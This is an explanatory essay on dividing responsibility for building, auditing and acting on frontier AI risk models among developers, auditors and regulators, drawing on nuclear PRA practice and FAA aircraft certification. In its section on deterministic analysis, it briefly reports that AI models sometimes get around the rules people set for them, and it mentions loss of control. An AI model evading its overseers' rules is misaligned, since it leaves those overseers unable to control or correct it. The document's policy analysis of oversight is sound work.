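# Who builds, audits and judges AI risk models: dividing responsibility between developers, auditors and regulators

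## What a risk model is and which jobs have to be divided

A risk model of an AI system traces how the system could lead to harm and estimates how likely and how severe that harm would be. Nuclear engineers have built large models of this kind since the 1970s, but the practice is new for AI. Under the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, companies that train frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) are expected to assess severe risks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), an account of a workshop with 22 experts, points out that these laws mostly don't specify how to do this.

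Some proposals would make the release of an AI system depend on the results of its risk model. Under such a regime, somebody has to build the model, somebody has to check it, and somebody has to act on the results. Who should do each job depends a good deal on what a risk model contains.

### Scenarios and estimates

The usual definition comes from two engineers. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, argued that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does happen? The analyst lists scenarios and answers all three questions for each, which gives a triplet of scenario *s*, probability *p* and damage *x*. The risk is the whole list:

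R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

*The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) defines a risk by three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. One example is a fire or explosion with a likelihood of 0.01% and consequences that include $100,000 of damage and two injuries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission works with the same three questions, and its definition of *Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA)* repeats them almost word for word.

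Kaplan and Garrick disliked the common shorthand "risk is probability times consequence" because it gives the same value to a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths and the certainty of one death, which hardly anyone would treat alike. They preferred a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the probability of at least that much. Since the analyst is also unsure of the probabilities, they ended up with a family of curves, one for each level of confidence.

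*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to AI. The method multiplies how often something sets off a chain of events by the probability that the chain runs to its end and by the harm that follows. Each factor is a range, mostly drawn from expert elicitation (a structured procedure for getting probability estimates from specialists). A computer samples from those ranges many times, so the result is a spread of possible damages.

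As an invented example, suppose 50 criminal groups each attempt a certain cyberattack four times a year. The attack has three steps, with success rates of 50%, 20% and 10%, so 1% of the 200 attempts succeed. That makes two successful attacks a year. If each causes $5 million in damage, the expected damage is $10 million a year.

### Why a test score is an input

AI developers publish safety frameworks that mostly rely on capability thresholds. The company tests what a model can do and adds safeguards once the model passes a set level. These tests measure a hazard, or source of danger, rather than the risk of harm. Kaplan and Garrick illustrate the difference with an ocean crossing. The ocean is a hazard, but the risk of crossing it is large in a rowboat and small in an ocean liner.

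Suppose, in the invented example, that a new AI model doubles the attackers' success rate at the second step. Expected damage rises to $20 million. If the same skill also doubles their success rate at the third step, it rises to $40 million. If the skill helps only at the second step, and defenders use the same model to halve the attackers' success rate at the third, expected damage returns to $10 million. A test of the second-step skill would give the same score in all three cases.

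Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, make the general point that a risk model should turn capability scores into an amount of harm and its likelihood. Murray and colleagues and Jackson and colleagues agree, but the three papers are not fully independent, because Malcolm Murray and Henry Papadatos of the research organisation SaferAI co-wrote all of them. The argument still seems sound. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025), a guest commentary, notes that a developer who ignores attackers' motives may underestimate the risk, while one who ignores the friction that slows any change in society may overestimate it.

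Most of the judgement in a risk model goes into converting test scores into estimates of risk. Murray and colleagues want to support claims of the form "if a model scores above X on this test, we can be 90% confident that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion". Somebody has to supply the link between score and damage, and at present it is mainly experts, who estimate how much a model with a given score would help an attacker. Jackson and colleagues report that test results do not translate cleanly into the quantities a risk model needs.

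A risk model also omits any scenario that nobody listed. Critics raised this objection to the first big reactor study in the 1970s, and Kaplan and Garrick conceded that any list is incomplete. They proposed adding a category called "other" and estimating its probability from the fact that nothing in it had happened yet. They also replied that the objection applies equally to any alternative to a reactor, so it cannot favour one option over another. That reply works when a decision-maker compares two options with similar gaps, but it helps much less when a regulator compares a single total risk estimate with a fixed limit, because every missing scenario makes the total too low. Participants in the 2026 workshop suggested that many current AI risk models may give only lower bounds for this reason.

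### Probabilistic and deterministic analysis

In a *probabilistic risk assessment* (PRA), analysts list as many accident sequences as they can and aim for realistic estimates of how often each would occur and with what consequences. In a *deterministic analysis*, they check whether the system withstands each of a short list of severe events, regardless of its probability. For a reactor, one such event is a sudden break in the cooling system. The analysts check whether the emergency cooling can still protect the core if the worst single failure of a safety system happens at the same time. They use pessimistic assumptions, and the answer is yes or no. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes the aim as demonstrating compliance with acceptance criteria "with adequate margins".

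Touzet and colleagues found both kinds of analysis, in different proportions, in all five fields they studied: nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which certifies that submarines stay watertight, does not base certification on probabilistic assessments because nobody can verify them. An inspector can examine a weld or a pressure test, but has much less to examine when given an estimate that something happens once in ten thousand years.

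Deterministic evidence would suit an AI regulator very well, if it were available. Touzet and colleagues argue that some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero, and that AI developers should have to give deterministic proofs against them. They explain that developers can't do so yet because nobody can list every credible accident for a general-purpose system, AI models sometimes get around the rules people set for them, and no one can safely stage a real loss of control as a test. Requiring a probability of zero is probably too strong anyway. Kaplan and Garrick held that safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes but never remove it, and a proof about an AI system would still rest on assumptions that could be false.

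### Safety cases and risk thresholds

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its writer starts from a claim, such as "this model cannot help a novice carry out a serious cyberattack", breaks it into smaller claims, attaches evidence to each, and considers what would defeat the argument. Someone building a risk model starts from a source of danger and follows events forward, or starts from a harm and works back to its causes. A safety case may include the claim that the developer has found and estimated all the main dangers, and the risk model is then the evidence for that claim.

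Touzet and colleagues warn against replacing risk modeling with a safety case, because the writer of a safety case looks for the minimum evidence that makes the claim of safety credible rather than for every route to harm. They cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who argued that people trying to prove a system safe tend to overlook evidence that it isn't. The criticism is fair, but a developer who hopes for a low risk estimate can also bias a risk model by choosing mild scenarios.

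Neither document specifies how much risk is too much. A regime also needs a *risk threshold*, the level of risk above which it will not accept an activity, stated before anyone runs the risk model. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. American aviation rules are far stricter, requiring that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A risk threshold limits harm in the world, whereas a capability threshold limits what an AI model can do in a test.

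No calculation yields the right threshold. Kaplan and Garrick argued that no risk is acceptable in isolation, because people take risks only for the benefits that come with them, and only when they can't get the same benefits more safely. Campos and colleagues concluded that regulators should in principle choose the threshold through a democratic process. They observed that in early 2025 developers were choosing it implicitly, through the safeguards they adopted.

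### Six jobs and who could do them

Responsibility could be divided among five kinds of actor. The *developer* is the company that trains the AI model. An *auditor* is an outside body that checks the developer's risk model, safety practices or legal compliance and reports an opinion. An *evaluator* tests the AI model directly, and may be a private organisation or a state institute. The *regulator* is a public authority with legal power to set requirements, demand information or restrict an activity. An *international body* can write standards for many countries.

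| Job | What it involves | Who could do it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setting the rules | Requiring a risk model, choosing the method, fixing the threshold | Legislature or regulator; an international body for shared standards; the developer, where no law applies |
| Building the model | Writing the scenarios and estimating each step | Developer; outside specialists; a state evaluator for scenarios that involve secret information |
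| Checking it | Testing the assumptions, the data and the choice of scenarios | The developer's internal auditors; an outside auditor; an evaluator; the regulator |
| Deciding on release | Comparing the result with the threshold, then allowing, restricting or refusing release | Regulator; the developer's management or board, where no licence is necessary |
| Sharing the results | Choosing who sees the conclusions, the scenarios and the underlying numbers | Developer; regulator; a neutral third party |
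| Answering for errors | Correcting a wrong model, paying for harm, losing a licence or accreditation | Developer; auditor; insurer; regulator |

One body can hold several of these jobs, but some combinations are worse than others. Participants in the 2026 workshop objected to an organisation selling services to a developer and later auditing it. Other combinations are harmless or even useful. For example, having both an internal and an external audit team gives two separate chances to catch a mistake.

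One body can also set rules that another enforces. The IAEA writes safety standards that countries use as a reference for their own regulations, but it treats the regulation of safety as a national responsibility. An international body for AI could likewise write the modelling standard and leave release decisions to each country.

The jobs also constrain one another. Jackson and colleagues observe that a regime with thresholds fixed in advance will probably need simpler and more repeatable models than one that uses modelling to explore unfamiliar dangers. Whoever sets the thresholds therefore limits which models a developer can sensibly build. Checking also depends on sharing, because an outsider can't challenge an assumption that the developer keeps secret.

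### The division that SaferAI sketched

Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, describe one way to divide the work. Regulators require developers to build risk models from explicit scenarios and to account for how the steps depend on one another (in the cyberattack example, one skill that helped at two steps quadrupled the damage). Developers do the modelling and express the result as a real-world harm and its probability. Independent experts audit their work. Regulators then compare the result with a threshold they have already set and decide whether to certify the system for deployment.

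This arrangement is appealing because the people who know the system do the technical work, while a public authority decides how much risk is acceptable. The paper offers it as an illustration and leaves the final choices to policymakers. It does not settle whether modelling should be mandatory, who would mandate it, who sets the standards, whether AI needs its own counterpart to the IAEA, who does the modelling, who audits it, or whether the public sees the results. It also leaves open how much risk society should tolerate, and whether regulators should compare results with a threshold or developers should use them as evidence in their own safety cases. That last choice shifts a lot of responsibility, because a safety case lets the developer frame the argument.

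Their list does not include liability for a wrong model. The 2026 workshop touched on only one aspect of liability, when participants asked what legal protection a developer, evaluator or government body would have if it disclosed a dangerous scenario before a fix existed.

### What the developer knows and what it stands to gain

An estimate of risk depends on what the person making it knows. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of a man who would have said there was no risk in reaching into his mailbox, because he didn't know that someone had put a rattlesnake in it. They add that two rational people with identical evidence must arrive at the same estimate.

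A developer holds the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the results of internal tests, and records of how customers use the system. Regulators and other outsiders see only what the developer shows them, unless the law or a contract entitles them to more.

The developer also has the most to gain from a low estimate. It earns money from a release, while much of the possible harm falls on other people. The AI Frontiers commentary gives the example of a terrorist who builds a biological weapon with the help of an AI system, in which case society bears the harm. Jackson and colleagues write that developers have strong commercial and geopolitical incentives to present risks as low.

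The developer can act on that incentive without lying. In the invented cyberattack example, changing the success rate at the last step from 10% to 5% halves the expected damage, and a reasonable expert might defend either figure. Researchers can check a flood model against records of past floods, but AI risk models describe catastrophes that have not happened, so there is no record to show that a figure is too low.

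If outsiders did the modelling, the conflict of interest would be weaker, but they would lack the developer's knowledge. Some of the workshop's participants preferred to have developers produce at least a baseline model and external evaluators validate, challenge or extend it using independent information. The independent information is the difficult part. An auditor who receives only the developer's files can check the arithmetic and the logic of the scenarios, but is unlikely to notice what the developer left out.

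## How a nuclear plant's risk model is built, checked and used

Nuclear regulators also know less than the companies they oversee, and they mostly deal with this by leaving each company responsible for safety and requiring it to show that its plant is safe. The first rule in the IAEA's *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006) is that prime responsibility for safety rests with whoever runs the facility. Under a second principle, governments should set up an independent regulator, but its licence does not relieve the operator of that responsibility. Nuclear liability law also makes the operator pay for much of the damage after an accident.

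In the United States, the regulator is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the company that holds the operating licence is the licensee. The rest of this account follows the PRA of an invented but fairly typical American reactor. Its licensee estimates that the core would be damaged about 4 times in 100,000 years of operation.

### Building the model

The licensee's engineers, often with hired consultants, start by listing events that could disrupt the plant, such as a broken pipe, a fire, an earthquake or a loss of grid power. For each event they draw an event tree, which branches according to whether each safety system works. They then use fault trees to trace the failure of a system back to particular pumps, valves and human mistakes. They take failure rates from the plant's records and from the rest of the industry. A computer adds up the frequencies of all the combinations that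 end in damaged fuel, and the sum is the *core damage frequency*.

Suppose the plant loses grid power 3 times in 100 years. It has two backup diesel generators, each of which fails on 1 in 20 demands, so if the failures are independent, both fail on 1 in 400. Suppose also that the crew fails to restore power in time on 1 in 20 of those occasions. This sequence then damages the core about 4 times in a million years:

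0.03 × 1/400 × 1/20 ≈ 0.000004 per year

But a batch of bad fuel could stop both generators at once. If such a shared fault disables both on 1 in 200 demands, the sequence becomes three times as frequent and makes up more than a quarter of the plant's total. Much of the skill in a PRA goes into finding these shared causes.

The model also has to match the current plant, so analysts walk through the buildings to check where cables run and how equipment is bolted down. Regulatory Guide 1.200, the NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020), sets out the duties of companies with newer "combined" licences, which cover both construction and operation. They must build a PRA before they load fuel and upgrade it every four years until the reactor closes permanently. Most American reactors run on older licences without these duties, but their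 owners keep PRAs largely because a good one helps them persuade the NRC to relax a requirement.

### Review by peers and by the NRC

Two engineering societies, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and the American Nuclear Society (ANS), wrote the standard for reactor PRAs. The NRC endorses it with some exceptions. The standard lists what an acceptable PRA must include but leaves the choice of method largely to the analyst. A team of outside specialists then reviews the licensee's PRA against the standard.

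The reviewers check the methods, the assumptions and the results. They walk the plant where the layout matters and compare the results with what they know of similar plants, so they may notice what the licensee left out. They write up each shortcoming as a formal finding. The licensee can fix the problem and have an independent team confirm the fix. Otherwise, each time it uses the PRA to support a request, it must show that the shortcoming doesn't matter for that request.

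Under the NRC's guide, nobody should review work that they or their current supervisor did or supervised, and each reviewer should have experience both doing and reviewing the kind of analysis in question. The guide does not exclude people who work for other power companies, and industry groups developed the review process and have run it for years. Reviewers from other power companies know the work well and have some reason to be strict, since one bad PRA could make the NRC more suspicious of other plants' PRAs. But a reviewer whose own plant will be reviewed next may prefer to be lenient.

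When a licensee follows the guide, the NRC's staff skip the in-depth review of the basic model and concentrate on its key assumptions and the problems that the peer reviewers found. This saves the agency a great deal of work, but the quality of its check then depends heavily on the quality of the peer review. In July 2000, while the standard was still a draft, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of independent experts who advise the NRC, warned in *Proposed Final ASME Standard for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that meeting the standard would not by itself be a valid reason to accept a PRA. The warning still holds, because an analyst can include every required element and still choose a poor model for one of them.

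### Asking permission for a change

The licensee now wants to test certain valves less often, which saves money but slightly raises the chance that one fails when needed. Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), describes how the agency judges such requests.

The limits derive from a safety goal that the NRC adopted in 1986: the risk from a nuclear plant should be no more than 0.1% of the other risks that the public faces. Nobody can measure that directly. The NRC therefore uses core damage frequency as a stand-in for the risk of fatal cancer, and the frequency of a large early release of radioactivity as a stand-in for the risk of early death. Each has its own set of limits, and a request has to satisfy both. For core damage, the guide sorts requests into three regions by the size of the increase:

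- In Region III the increase is below 1 in a million a year. The NRC will consider the request without a calculation of the plant's total, unless there are signs that the total is well above 1 in 10,000.
- In Region II the increase is between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000. The NRC will consider the request only if the licensee can reasonably show that the total is below 1 in 10,000.
- In Region I the increase is above 1 in 100,000, and the NRC would not normally consider the request.

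Testing the valves less often would add 3 in a million to the plant's core damage frequency. The new total would be 4.3 in 100,000:

0.00004 + 0.000003 = 0.000043 per year

The increase falls in Region II and the total is well below 1 in 10,000, so the NRC will consider the request. Suppose the licensee then proposes a bigger change that adds 3 in 100,000 to the original figure. The total would be 7 in 100,000, still below 1 in 10,000, but the increase alone puts the request in Region I. The NRC deliberately chose this stricter policy over letting plants raise their risk all the way to the limit. It wanted a margin because risk estimates are uncertain and new safety problems keep turning up even in a mature industry.

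A licensee might try to get around the limit by splitting one large change into ten small ones, so the guide also covers tracking the cumulative effect of changes.

The NRC deliberately blurs the boundaries between the regions. A licensee just over a line can argue that its PRA exaggerates some risks or leaves out some benefits of the change, and the NRC may agree. The NRC is less flexible where it lets licensees approve certain changes themselves. A licensee over the line there can't treat the guideline as met, though it can bring the change to the NRC with more information. That seems a sensible way to delegate, since the licensee gets no discretion over its own borderline cases.

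To be approved, even a change with a low estimated risk must comply with existing regulations (or come with a formal request for an exemption), keep adequate safety margins, preserve several independent layers of protection, and allow the licensee to monitor its effects. The NRC sets these extra conditions partly because it accepts that every PRA is incomplete. For example, analysts have no accepted way to calculate how a badly run organisation affects the risk.

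### The NRC's own models and inspectors

The NRC also has its own risk model of every operating reactor. Idaho National Laboratory maintains these Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) models for the agency. In 2024 there were 67, along with six for new designs. They share a common format, which makes plants easier to compare, but they usually contain less detail than the licensee's PRA. Only 23 of the 67 covered fires, for instance. Much of the information in them also comes from the licensees, so a SPAR model is a useful but not fully independent check on the licensee's PRA.

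The NRC has stationed *resident inspectors* at plants since the late 1970s, usually at least two to a site. They work there every day and can enter the control room without an appointment. The agency has long limited how many years an inspector may stay at one plant, so that inspectors don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

When inspectors find a problem that the licensee should have prevented, the NRC gives it a colour according to its safety significance. For reactor accidents, the colour depends mainly on the increase in core damage frequency, averaged over a year. A fault that adds 12 in 100,000 a year but lasts only one month counts as 1 in 100,000. The boundaries match those for requested changes:

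| Increase in core damage frequency per year | If the licensee asks for it | If inspectors find it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1 in a million | Region III: the NRC considers it | Green |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Region II: the NRC considers it if the total is low enough | White |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Region I: the NRC would not normally consider it | Yellow |
| Above 1 in 10,000 | Region I: the NRC would not normally consider it | Red |

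Most findings are Green. A White finding or worse brings extra inspections, so licensees have good reason to dispute the estimate, and they have a formal way to do so. The NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2026), an inspection report on a reactor in Michigan, records two Green findings by radiation specialists. The NRC gave the owner 30 days to contest them and made the report public.

A much more serious dispute arose at Arkansas Nuclear One, where a temporary crane collapsed in March 2013 and dropped a generator part weighing about 500 tons. The accident killed a worker and cut off grid power to one of the two reactors. A year later the NRC proposed a Red finding for that reactor, meaning it estimated the added risk at above 1 in 10,000. The owner, Entergy, disputed the estimate and presented further information at a conference in May 2014. In June the NRC issued a Yellow finding instead.

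NRC inspectors concluded that the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska was less ready for a Missouri River flood than its owner believed. The owner contested the proposed Yellow finding, but the NRC confirmed it in October 2010 and the plant improved its flood defences. The river flooded the site the following June, when the reactor was already shut down for refuelling. The water seems to have peaked below the level at which the NRC expected the old defences to fail, so the flood did not show whose estimate was better.

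In both cases the NRC made the final decision, but it had to explain its estimate to a company that had done its own analysis. Some people in the industry are uneasy about this arrangement. Kee and Johnson, an academic and a consultant, compared how the two sides judge PRA applications. They concluded that the regulator's role in reviewing risk analyses conflicts with the owner's role in a few narrow but important areas, notably design decisions.

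### How licensees came to build the models

The Atomic Energy Commission, the government agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power, commissioned the first full reactor PRA in 1972 from a team led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The newly created NRC published it in 1975 as the Reactor Safety Study, better known as WASH-1400. The team modelled two reactors and estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. The executive summary compared the danger to the public from 100 reactors with the danger from meteorites, and supporters of nuclear power emphasized this comparison.

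After heavy criticism of the study, the NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. In 1978 the group reported that the method was sound and that the NRC should use it more. But it also found that the study greatly understated the uncertainty, was very hard to follow, and had an executive summary that described the results poorly. The group could not tell whether the estimated probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and stated that it no longer regarded the overall risk estimate as reliable, but it kept the method.

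Two months later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Deterministic safety rules focused on the sudden break of a large pipe, while WASH-1400 had drawn attention to small leaks and human error. The accident therefore did much to revive interest in PRA, even though the study's estimate of total risk was still in doubt.

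The owners of the Zion plant in Illinois and the Indian Point plant in New York then commissioned their own PRAs in the early 1980s, partly from Garrick's consulting firm, and the NRC had a national laboratory review them. The work is divided in roughly the same way today. In 1988 the NRC asked every licensee to examine its plant for weaknesses in severe accidents. In 1995, twenty years after the first study, it adopted a general policy of using PRA more widely, alongside its deterministic rules. It still doesn't base decisions on the risk estimate alone.

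WASH-1400 also shows that a government model may not be neutral. Its sponsor had a stake in the result, and outsiders could not easily check the work. Peer review, published standards and explicit treatment of uncertainty all address faults that the Lewis group found.

### The British safety case

British regulators rely less on fixed numbers. According to Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, the operator of a British plant must submit a safety case that sets out the hazards and shows that it has reduced the risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). This means showing that further reductions would cost far more than they were worth. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) judges each case individually, and the operator must keep the safety case up to date.

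The ONR also uses numerical targets, and a PRA is normally part of the evidence. The licensee of the hypothetical American reactor meets the numerical test once the total is comfortably below 1 in 10,000 and the proposed increase is small. A British operator with the same figures would still have to explain why it had not made a cheap improvement that would lower them further.

This approach keeps up the pressure to improve and works well for unusual designs, for which nobody has agreed on a number. But it demands more from the regulator, because deciding whether a cost is out of proportion to a benefit takes judgement. A weak or understaffed agency could struggle to challenge a company that wrote the whole case. Decisions are also harder to compare between plants.

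### Capture at Fukushima

Japan also had licences, inspections and a dedicated nuclear regulator when a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011 and three reactor cores melted. In July 2012, an independent commission set up by the Japanese parliament and led by the medical scientist Kiyoshi Kurokawa called the accident man-made. It blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO).

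The commission described a clear case of regulatory capture. The safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and it had less expertise than the companies it oversaw. A long loss of all electrical power destroyed the reactors. Regulators had told the operators that they need not plan for one because it was so unlikely, and had then asked the operators to write the justification for that decision.

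TEPCO also had information that the regulator lacked. In 2008 it calculated that a tsunami at the site could reach 15.7 metres, far above the existing defences. It gave the safety agency that figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami struck. In 2012 Japan created a new regulator outside the ministry.

TEPCO already had the crucial estimate, so a better risk model would not have been enough to prevent this. The regulator lacked both the expertise to produce its own estimate and the independence to insist on seeing TEPCO's. Resident inspectors and SPAR models partly protect the NRC from the same problem, but only while it has the staff and freedom to use them.

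### American reform since 2025

The American system is changing quickly. On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to speed up licensing and undertake a "wholesale revision" of its regulations (quoted in *Navigating Nuclear*, a 2026 briefing by the law firm K&L Gates). Some of the resulting work makes PRA more central to licensing, and some of it reduces outside checking.

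The main change of the first kind is Part 53, a new set of licensing rules that took effect on 29 April 2026. Congress had ordered it years before the executive order. According to Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026), the NRC had explored ways to build risk analysis into its regulations since the mid-2000s, but the existing frameworks remained prescriptive and tied to water-cooled reactors. Part 53 is a voluntary alternative for any type of reactor. Because it relies on risk-informed methods, Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* advises applicants to start their PRAs early. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a much broader overhaul. According to Power Magazine, it would extend risk-informed methods and create alternatives to prescriptive requirements.

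Meanwhile, in March 2026 the NRC's commissioners approved changes that, together with other recent and proposed ones, reduce routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. Routine inspections had taken 2,012 hours a year at each site, according to one commissioner's vote published by the NRC, so a 38% cut would leave about 1,250. A major engineering inspection will take place every three years instead of every year. By 2028, licensees will also take over the mock attacks that test plant security, with the NRC observing, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

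The NRC justifies the cuts with 25 years of evidence that plants have become safer. That is a reasonable argument for inspecting less, but plants improved while inspection hours stayed close to their original level of 2,165, so the evidence can't show how plants will perform with far fewer hours.

In November 2026 the NRC also announced a rule that narrows the expert advice it receives, by focusing the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards on novel or safety-significant matters. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), which carries the NRC's statement, quotes the committee's chairman supporting the rule.

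Others worry about the revisions' combined effect. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), a think tank, warned that they must not damage public confidence in independent, expert oversight. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray counted 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents under revision. They asked the NRC for its staff's formal dissents, and for the level of performance that would lead it to restore a requirement it had removed. The second request seems especially useful, because a regulator that relaxes its checks when the risk looks low should decide in advance what evidence would change its mind.

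### What AI lacks

Much of this system depends on known physics. Engineers can calculate how long fuel takes to overheat without cooling water. Nearly every serious reactor accident also involves core damage, so they can use its frequency as a common measure of risk. An AI-assisted cyberattack, an engineered pandemic and a loss of control over an AI system share no such step, so no single frequency could represent the risk of all three. Touzet and colleagues add that developers have no complete blueprint of an AI model's internal logic, because training produces that logic and nobody designs it part by part.

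Failure data matter as much. Core damage is too rare for its frequency to be estimated by counting past cases, but pumps and generators fail often enough across the industry that the "1 in 20" for a diesel generator can come from maintenance records. The success rates in the earlier cyberattack example would come mostly from expert judgement. The lack of data also makes AI risk models harder to peer-review. Reactor reviewers can compare a PRA with accepted methods and with dozens of similar plants, while AI reviewers have less to compare against. An AI standard written before anyone knows which methods work could make risk models more alike without making them more accurate.

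Reactors also change slowly. A plant runs for decades, so a four-year upgrade cycle is reasonable, and the NRC can maintain its own risk model of each plant. AI developers release new AI models every few months, and a new round of training can change a system's behaviour in unplanned ways. A regulator that copied the SPAR programme would have to rebuild its risk models constantly or take most of their content from developers.

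Other features depend much less on the technology. A regulator could put the burden of proof on an AI developer, bar reviewers from judging their own work, station inspectors inside the company and publish the outcome of disputes. None of these measures requires a calculation like core damage frequency. The NRC's reliance on peer review would be harder to copy, because the NRC reserves the right to examine a PRA in more depth when a request is novel or uses new methods, and for now almost every risk model of a frontier AI system would fit that description.

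## How an aircraft's safety assessment is built, delegated and approved

The NRC relies on outside peers for much of its checking, whereas the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation in the United States, relies on the manufacturer's own employees. A manufacturer needs a *type certificate* for each new design and an *airworthiness certificate* for each aircraft it builds, and its employees can do much of the FAA's work on both.

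### Classifying failures

The main American rule on aircraft systems is 14 CFR 25.1309, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations. It requires a *system safety assessment*, which the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) defines as a structured process for identifying the risks in a design and showing that its systems meet safety requirements. Most manufacturers follow ARP4761A, a method published by the engineering society SAE International. The FAA accepts this method but does not require it.

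The manufacturer's engineers first list what the aircraft has to do, such as slowing down on the runway or holding a steady height. For each function, they ask what would happen if it stopped or started at the wrong moment, and classify the result by severity, which determines how rare the failure must be. The limits below come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guide to complying with the rule.

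| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 (no calculation required) |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew may be unable to cope, a few people seriously hurt or killed | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion, and no single failure may cause it |

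The figure of one in a billion comes from a calculation based on past accidents. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failed systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one accident per 10 million hours for all systems together. They then assumed, without counting them, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided the allowance equally among them. The resulting target has lasted for decades.

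For comparison, 4,800 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years would accumulate about 430 million hours. A failure as likely as the limit allows would probably not happen in that time.

Once the engineers have classified a failure, they use fault trees, as in a reactor PRA, to estimate its probability. Suppose that an invented flight-control computer would crash the aircraft if both of its sensors gave false readings, and that each sensor fails once in 20,000 hours. On a one-hour flight the probability that both fail is:

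1/20,000 × 1/20,000 = 2.5 in a billion

The FAA may accept this, because it can treat a result within a factor of three of the target as close enough. But the calculation assumes that somebody notices and replaces a broken sensor before the next flight. If one of the sensors could stay broken unnoticed for 100 hours, it would already be broken on 1 flight in 400 on average, and the combined probability would be 50 times higher. The FAA tightened its rules on such hidden failures in 2024. If ice could disable both sensors at once, the FAA would count that as a single failure, and the design would not pass, however rare the ice was.

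Pilots are harder to include in the calculation. Analysts of nuclear plants estimate how often operators make mistakes, but the FAA doesn't consider such estimates feasible for aircraft crews. The manufacturer instead has to check that pilots will recognise a failure and have a reasonable chance of responding in time. If the warning is recognisable and the work isn't excessive, the analysis may assume that they respond correctly. The FAA took the same approach when it certified the 737 MAX. A manufacturer that is too optimistic about pilots can therefore classify a failure as less severe than it is, and no later step in the calculation corrects the error.

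### Failures that the manufacturer must assume

The ban on catastrophic single failures is a deterministic requirement, and several others concern engines. A twin-engined airliner must be able to continue its take-off and climb away if one engine stops at the worst moment. The engine's maker must also release a fan blade at full speed in a test and show that the casing contains the damage.

No practical casing could stop a large piece of a heavy spinning disc, so section 25.1309 does not cover a burst disc. A separate rule, 25.903(d)(1), requires the manufacturer to take design precautions to minimise the danger if one does burst. Under FAA guidance, the manufacturer assumes that a third of the disc flies out and cuts any pipe or cable in its path. Designers therefore route vital controls along separate paths. The guidance still allows up to a 1 in 20 chance that such a fragment destroys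 the aircraft.

In July 1989 a disc burst in the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 and disabled all three of its hydraulic systems. The manufacturer had thought the loss of all three so unlikely that the crew had no procedure for it, and more than 110 people died in the crash landing at Sioux City, Iowa. Under a rule that assumes the disc has already burst, the designer can't rely on a low estimate of the probability of a burst. An AI regulator could use the same type of rule without a blueprint of the AI model, by requiring a developer to assume that any one safeguard has failed and then show that the others prevent the harm.

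### Company employees who act for the FAA

The FAA delegates work to companies through a programme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). A company with this authorisation sets up a unit of its own employees who can approve designs, tests and finished aircraft on the FAA's behalf. Boeing pays the members of its unit, known as *authorised representatives*, but they are supposed to act for the FAA and the flying public. The FAA (2026) describes the unit as "an independent group within the company". At the time of the MAX crashes, it had roughly 1,500 members, overseen by an FAA office of a few dozen people.

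Supporters of delegation argue that the FAA has too much certification work for its own staff. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2004 that people outside the FAA carried out more than 90% of its certification activities. In March 2019 Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told a Senate committee that ending delegation would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Supporters also argue that the people who best understand a new flight-control system usually work for the company that designed it, and that a government agency has trouble matching their pay.

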